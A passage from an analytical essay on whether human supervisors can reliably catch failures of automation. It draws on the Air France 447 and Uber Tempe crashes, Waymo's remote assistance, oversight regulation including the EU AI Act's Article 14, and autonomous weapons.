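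The old figures were hard to compare because a careful driver takes over more often than a careless one. But the narrower definition could miss the kind of error that mattered in Tempe. Uber's system recorded no fault that night. If an attentive operator had braked for Herzberg, the company could have called it a precaution and perhaps not reported it. Whether it would have had to report it depends largely on whether the regulator counts a wrong prediction by working equipment as a malfunction.

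### Remote staff

Driverless services have moved the human backup out of the car. When the car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests an action but does not usually steer or brake. Unlike Uber's operator, the assistant does not have to watch an uneventful road for hours or notice a problem unprompted. But the assistant sees only what the car sends, and gets no request when the software makes an error with high confidence.

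Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their cars need help, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Assuming that an average request takes 30 seconds and every car is on the road, Waymo's 70 assistants could answer at most 2.8 requests per car per hour, working without a pause (author's arithmetic). The true rate could be far lower.

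Markey, a Democratic critic of the industry, found large differences between the companies. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Waymo's delay was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad, and they hold a local driving licence instead of an American one. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

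His report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but he acknowledges that no one has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A car at 35 mph travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds. It travels much further while a person reads a question and thinks, so a faster connection would not make an assistant useful in an emergency like Tempe, which the car has to handle itself. Several companies say that a car that cannot reach its assistant in time will normally pull over.

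The companies also told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. No one was hurt.

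NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) presents these facts as preliminary findings. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and it is unclear what the assistant could see. This human backup had a specific question to answer while the car was stationary, and the answer still made the situation worse. If the car had waited until the bus moved off, it would have been safe without help.

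California's new rules set training standards for remote staff. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people who drive remotely need a special permit, while assistants need only a valid driving licence. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Neither requirement tests whether an assistant can interpret a scene correctly from a video feed, which was the task in Austin.

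There are no federal standards for remote assistance. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA invited comments on new guidance that would cover it, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A week earlier the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had asked Congress to require safety management systems across the industry. The NTSB had recommended such a system only to Uber. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced a bill covering where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable.

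NHTSA also allowed Zoox, a robotaxi company, to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years, although they do not meet several federal standards written for ordinary cars. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) notes that the agency can adjust what it authorises as the technology develops, and that Zoox still needs permission from individual states. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) describes the decision as part of a move towards cars that may eventually lack brake pedals as well as steering wheels. A passenger in such a car who saw someone step into the road could not steer or brake.

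## What the two accidents show about relying on supervisors

The table sets out what the Air France copilots and the Uber operator had to work with.

| | Flight 447 | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given | An alarm as soon as the autopilot disconnected, but no message naming the speed fault | None until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Time available | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, and about two minutes before recovery became very unlikely | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver |
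| Attention | Both copilots at work on the problem throughout | Operator looking down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds |
| Understanding | Copilots knew they had lost their speed readings but never recognised the stall | Almost none needed, since a person was in the road |
| Skill required | Gentle hand-flying at high altitude, then stall recovery | Ordinary braking |
| Prior knowledge of the hazard | Airbus, the airline and regulators knew about iced probes, and the copilots had practised a low-altitude version | Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers |
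| Other safeguards | Automatic stall protection lost along with the speed readings, captain resting | Volvo's automatic braking switched off, second operator removed, Uber's own braking delayed |

The Air France pilots misunderstood their situation despite an alarm, while the Uber operator did not see a simple hazard. The pilots also had nearly thirty times as long to respond as the most generous estimate for the operator, so extra time is of little use to someone who has misread the problem. The two accidents also need different remedies. The two copilots were already absorbed in their instruments, so an alarm that sounds when a person looks away would not have helped them. Nor would a clearer fault message have helped the operator, who was not looking at the road.

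### Known hazards and novel ones

The two accidents provide little evidence about whether a human backup can catch a failure that nobody anticipated, because the organisations involved knew about both hazards. The BEA describes the icing of pitot probes in cruise as "known but misunderstood" at the time, and Airbus had a procedure for it. Uber had prepared its operators for jaywalkers.

A hazard can still be new to whoever has to deal with it. The Air France copilots had never practised for this fault at high altitude. In Tempe, the software could not handle the crossing, but the operator said it was familiar to her. A human backup should be most useful when the person is familiar with a hazard that the software cannot handle.

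People who fail with a known hazard might do even worse with an unknown one. This is plausible for Flight 447, where the copilots' trouble began with a fault they could not interpret. In Tempe, the kind of hazard made no difference, because the operator was looking down and would have missed a traffic cone as easily as she missed Herzberg.

In both cases, a person could also have acted safely without knowing what had gone wrong with the automation. A driver who sees someone in the road can brake, however the software has classified that person. A pilot in level cruise can keep the nose and thrust roughly where they are without knowing why the autopilot disconnected. General responses like these are the best hope against an unforeseen failure because they do not require anyone to have identified its cause in advance.

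The BEA criticises aviation's safety model for relying so heavily on that first response. It depends on pilots to steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault well enough to find the right entry in a "dictionary of procedures". On Flight 447, the copilot's inputs upset the flight path, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Without a diagnosis, the crew never reached the procedure that would have helped them steady the aircraft. The investigators call this a "common failure mode" because one lapse defeated both lines of defence. When a fault is truly novel, the dictionary has no entry for it, so safety depends entirely on the pilots steadying the aircraft.

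Crews have occasionally handled failures for which they had no procedure. In July 1989, an engine on United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled all the hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. No procedure existed because the manufacturer and the regulator had considered such a failure practically impossible. The crew steered towards Sioux City, Iowa, by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The case shows that people can sometimes handle a novel failure, but not how often they will.

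### What accident files leave out

The two accidents also can't show how often human backups fail. Investigators study accidents because a backup has already failed, and they rarely hear about the times when one worked. Suppose that human backups succeed in 99% of emergencies, and investigators examine every failure but only one success in a hundred. Out of 10,000 emergencies, their files would contain 100 failures and 99 successes (author's arithmetic, with invented rates). Someone relying on those files would conclude that human backups fail about half the time.

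The earlier flights with iced probes are a small sample of successful rescues, and the BEA explains why more did not come to light. Crews often described incidents too vaguely for anyone to recognise their importance at first, and by the time someone did, the cockpit recording was usually gone. The French authority also received so many reports, of such varying seriousness, that it had trouble sorting them.

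Missing evidence can also make human backups seem more reliable than they are. In the known incidents, no aircraft had strayed far from its path, so Air France, Airbus and the regulators considered the risk under control. They therefore failed to notice that crews repeatedly did not use the official procedure. The crews had rescued those flights, but this did not show that the backup worked as its designers assumed.

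The authority also could not learn much from watching crews at work. According to the BEA, inspectors carried out about 80 checks a year on Air France, which operated some 350,000 flights, or roughly one check per 4,000 flights. Pilots know what an inspector expects and generally behave accordingly. A crew's value as a backup depends on how it performs on an ordinary night, and a check measures only what the crew can do when someone is watching.

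Whenever an operator took control of an Uber test car, two icons appeared on the car's tablet for ten seconds. The operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially dangerous, or "Autonomy" if the software had only behaved oddly. With those records and the video from each car, Uber could have estimated how often its operators prevented a collision and how quickly they reacted. The NTSB describes the icons but gives no totals, so the public record covers the failure in Tempe without showing how often operators prevented a collision.

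An accident can show that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it unfolds. The Tempe crash shows that a trained operator with a clean disciplinary record can look away from the road for most of the last six seconds before impact, and that a company can have a camera pointed at her and not know she is looking away. Estimating how often such failures happen would require data from ordinary trips.

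### Taking the person out

A third response is to remove the human. In Tempe, the operator touched the wheel too late to matter, so an empty car running the same software would have hit Herzberg at about the same speed. The useful comparison is with a car that had another safeguard, such as Volvo's braking system, which might well have prevented the crash without any action by the driver.

Flight 447 better supports the argument for removing the human, because the pilot flying actively made the situation worse. Without his inputs, the aircraft would have stayed near its altitude. According to the BEA, even in alternate law the flight controls tend to hold the aircraft's vertical path, so the pilot only has to keep the wings level.

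An automatic mode that held the wings level and the nose steady would not have needed an airspeed reading. It could have relied on inertial sensors, which measure the aircraft's attitude from its own motion and have no opening for ice to block. The main objection is that the engines were producing too little thrust, so the aircraft would have slowed down. In level flight the loss of speed per second is

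a = g(1 − k) / E

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, k is the thrust as a share of what level flight needs, and E is the ratio of lift to drag. If k was 0.7 and E was 18, both assumed values, the aircraft would have lost about 0.16 metres per second every second. Over the 61 seconds for which the worst-affected display may have been wrong, that comes to 10 metres per second, compared with about 40 for the climb (author's arithmetic). On these assumptions, the automatic mode would have kept the aircraft well clear of a stall until the readings recovered.

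A safeguard helps only if the fault it is meant to cover does not disable it too. The A330 had a separate control mode for abnormal attitudes, but the computers had rejected all three sources of air data, so only inertial readings could trigger it. According to the BEA, those readings never met the conditions. The aircraft was falling with its wings at an extreme angle to the oncoming air, but its pitch and bank were not extreme enough. It had also lost its automatic stall protection for a similar reason.

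An independent safeguard can also act when it shouldn't. The software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes responded to a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor, and the pilots could not overcome it. Uber feared false alarms for the same reason, though much less was at stake in each one.

Whether to keep the person then depends on how often they help and how often they do damage. Suppose that the automation needs rescuing f times in a million hours, that an automatic safeguard handles a share s of those cases, and that a person would save a share r of the rest. If the same person turns a harmless situation into an accident h times in a million hours, keeping them is safer when

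f(1 − s)r > h

If a safeguard handles 85 of 100 emergencies and a person saves half of the rest, the person prevents 7.5 accidents. They are worth keeping even if they cause two. If the safeguard improves until it handles 98 of the 100, the person prevents only one accident and still causes two (author's arithmetic, with invented figures). This is a version of Bainbridge's point about successful automation. A person can stop being worth keeping as the safeguard improves, even if their own performance stays the same.

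Nobody has measured h for either system, but the two accidents suggest that it differs a great deal between them. An inattentive test driver mostly fails to help, whereas a startled pilot can crash a sound aircraft. The remote assistant who gave the Waymo car in Austin the wrong advice also made things worse. Evidence that people miss hazards is therefore a weak argument for removing them, much weaker than evidence that they often intervene wrongly would be.

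### One supervisor in place of several safeguards

The two accidents bear most directly on whether a company can do without other safeguards once it has named a supervisor. If three independent safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If the supervisor is the only safeguard left, one hazard in ten gets through, so accidents become a hundred times more likely even though the supervisor is as good as before.

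Uber did something close to this when it dropped the other safeguards listed in the table and rarely checked on the one remaining operator. The NTSB writes that the company's strategy assumed the operator would be attentive and recognise a hazard in time. Uber had practical reasons for dropping the other safeguards, and the record does not show that it did so because it trusted the operator. But each decision was acceptable only if she was very reliable, and Uber had not measured how reliable she was.

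The same mistake occurred in a milder form in aviation. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had treated the risk of lost airspeed as mitigated because a procedure for it existed. EASA reviewed the icing events before the accident and decided not to make new probes compulsory, since crews were expected to cope. The investigators add that certification assumes pilots have had suitable training, but that no method exists for checking whether a training programme is suitable.

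The arithmetic above also assumes that safeguards fail independently, which is often untrue of people who know about each other. Flight 447 had a second group of supervisors, the air traffic controllers on either side of the ocean. According to the BEA, the Brazilian controller expected his colleague in Dakar to call if the aircraft did not make contact. The controller in Dakar was waiting to hear from the one in Sal, in Cape Verde. Radio contact often failed in that area, so nobody found the silence strange. The crew was due to report at about 2:20 a.m., six minutes after the crash, but the first alert did not go out from Madrid until 8:22. None of the controllers could have saved the aircraft, but their delay shows how three attentive professionals can provide less protection than one who knows he is responsible.

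Something similar may have happened on the road. The NTSB says Herzberg could have seen the car's headlights from about 350 feet away. The methamphetamine level in her blood strongly indicated impairment, which may explain why she crossed. But the investigators could not rule out the possibility that she saw the car and assumed it would brake for her. Most people who cross a road make an assumption like this about drivers, and they are usually right.

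Regulators had also relied on the supervisor in place of other protections. When Uber began testing in Arizona, a 2015 executive order required only that someone inside or outside an automated vehicle direct its movement if necessary. Federal guidance encouraged developers to consider whether monitoring the driver's engagement was "reasonable and appropriate", which the NTSB called a weak case for monitoring. By late 2019, 16 developers had sent the federal regulator a voluntary safety report, while 62 held permits to test in California.

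The agency traced part of the problem to the traditional arrangement, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. In an automated test car, it may not be obvious whether the car or the person is in control. A supervisor makes this regulatory gap easy to overlook, because each regulator can point to a person behind the wheel.

### Human oversight in law and policy

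Legislators have also relied on human supervisors for systems other than vehicles. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 40 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and concludes that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

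He proposes moving the burden to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Such a rule would have required Uber to show how often its operators watched the road before it relied on them. That requirement is much harder to meet than naming an operator, but Uber already had the cameras it would have needed.

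Green's main subject is officials who review an algorithm's recommendation about a person. Unlike pilots and drivers, these officials may have hours to decide and may never learn whether the decision was right. They can also have too much work, whereas the operator in Tempe had too little. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports his comment to the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review, though he was discussing reviewers at online platforms. Boredom and overload can both make a reviewer ineffective, but a shorter shift or an attention alarm would do little for someone who has a hundred cases to clear by the evening.

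In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a related argument about what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see that an algorithm lacks some human ability and add a person to supply it, assuming that the strengths of the two will simply combine. But a person and a machine working together have problems that neither has alone, such as a clumsy handover. Flight 447 fits this description well. The autopilot flew competently until it lost its data, the copilots were qualified, and the trouble arose when control passed to them. The professors want the law to regulate the combined system instead of merely requiring a human in it.

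Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act partly addresses this. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

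The Act leaves the design of aircraft and cars largely to other European legislation and excludes military systems, so Article 14 would not have governed either accident directly. The accidents are still a useful test of its wording. Uber's operator could have satisfied much of the list. She had learned the system's limitations, and pressing the brake would have disengaged it and stopped the car. But there was no effective check that she was watching, and Article 14 sets no minimum for how often overseers must catch an error. The A330 would have done worse on the list, because its displays did not help the crew interpret the anomaly and an aircraft at 35,000 feet has nothing like a stop button.

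For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because two reviewers who see each other's answers could each rely on someone else to raise the alarm, as the controllers on either side of the Atlantic did.

### Reasons to keep a person in control

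Crootof and her co-authors point out that people have other roles in these systems besides correcting mistakes. A person can give reasons for a decision, treat the individual it affects with respect, take responsibility for it, or slow the process down. The two accidents are evidence about how people catch errors within seconds or minutes. They provide little evidence about the other roles, which some of the best arguments for human control depend on.

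The most common argument for keeping a human supervisor is legal responsibility. A court can question a person, weigh their reasons and punish them, and none of this makes sense for software. If no human decides to deny someone bail or fire a missile, a victim may have nobody to hold to account. But this can work badly, as in Arizona, where prosecutors charged only the operator, much as one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. French courts convicted two companies even though no pilot was alive to prosecute, so prosecuting the person at the controls is not the only way to hold someone accountable. Legislators could also make the developer liable in advance.

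An organisation should not count a person it keeps for legal reasons as a safety measure. It may need someone to sign off a decision and answer for it, but a signature does not measure how many errors that person catches. Confusing legal responsibility with the ability to catch errors was dangerous in Tempe, where the operator's presence satisfied the state's requirements and the car's safety also depended on her.

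The other main argument is that people have judgment that machines lack. A driver can guess from someone's posture that they are about to step off the kerb, and a reviewer can see that a rule would produce a cruel result in a case its drafters never imagined. The crew of United 232 still knew what they were trying to achieve after they had lost every normal means of achieving it. Machines are improving at much of this, so the argument is weaker where it rests on perception. It is stronger where people disagree about the right result, because better software doesn't settle who should have the authority to decide.

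Judgment of this kind takes time, so it works best before the system starts or in decisions that can wait, and worst in the last few seconds before an impact. Uber's managers exercised human control when they chose a 45 mph limit and a single operator, and they had months to think about both. The company later restricted its cars to 25 mph on a short loop, which made the system safer without requiring anyone to react quickly. Human control over where and how a system operates can therefore be valuable even if its supervisors are poor at catching individual mistakes.

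### Where the comparison with weapons weakens

The role of human supervisors is also a central issue in debates about autonomous weapons. A US Department of Defense directive of 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced. Neither phrase specifies how much time, information or attention a supervisor needs.

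Some writers in this field have used Flight 447 to fill the gap. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, presents the accident in *Army of None* (2018) as a case of people misunderstanding a complex automated system. Elish's account of misplaced blame also applies to a soldier who approves targets chosen by a machine.

The military has closer examples. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and its operators, like the Tempe operator, had only moments to intervene. They also had to interpret a misleading display, as the Air France copilots did. Both civil accidents are relevant to that extent, since attention and understanding can fail in a command post as they do in a cockpit.

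The comparison is weaker in other respects, because neither accident involved an enemy who had studied the system in order to defeat it. An enemy can disguise a target, jam the link to the supervisor or send so many false signals that the operators stop believing them. A record of successful rescues is less reassuring against an enemy, who will look for situations the record does not cover. Two safeguards that fail independently in peacetime may also fail together if an enemy attacks both.

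It is also harder to know whether the supervisor was right. Investigators could establish that the A330 had stalled and that a woman was crossing the road. After an air strike, the two sides may never agree on whether the dead were fighters or civilians, and the evidence may be under rubble in enemy territory. Without a reliable answer, nobody can calculate how often supervisors catch errors, and institutions may be unable to produce the proof that Green wants from them. Training is also harder, because people learn slowly when they never find out how their decisions turned out.

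The civil cases also had a fairly safe default. A supervisor who was unsure what the automation was doing could have stopped the car, or held the aircraft's attitude until the speed readings returned. The obvious equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire, but that is not always safe. It protects a civilian whom the system has mistaken for a soldier, but a Patriot crew that holds fire against a real missile may let it kill the people they are defending. The operator has to identify the target before knowing which choice is safe, so confusion is far more dangerous than it would have been for a driver ready to brake.
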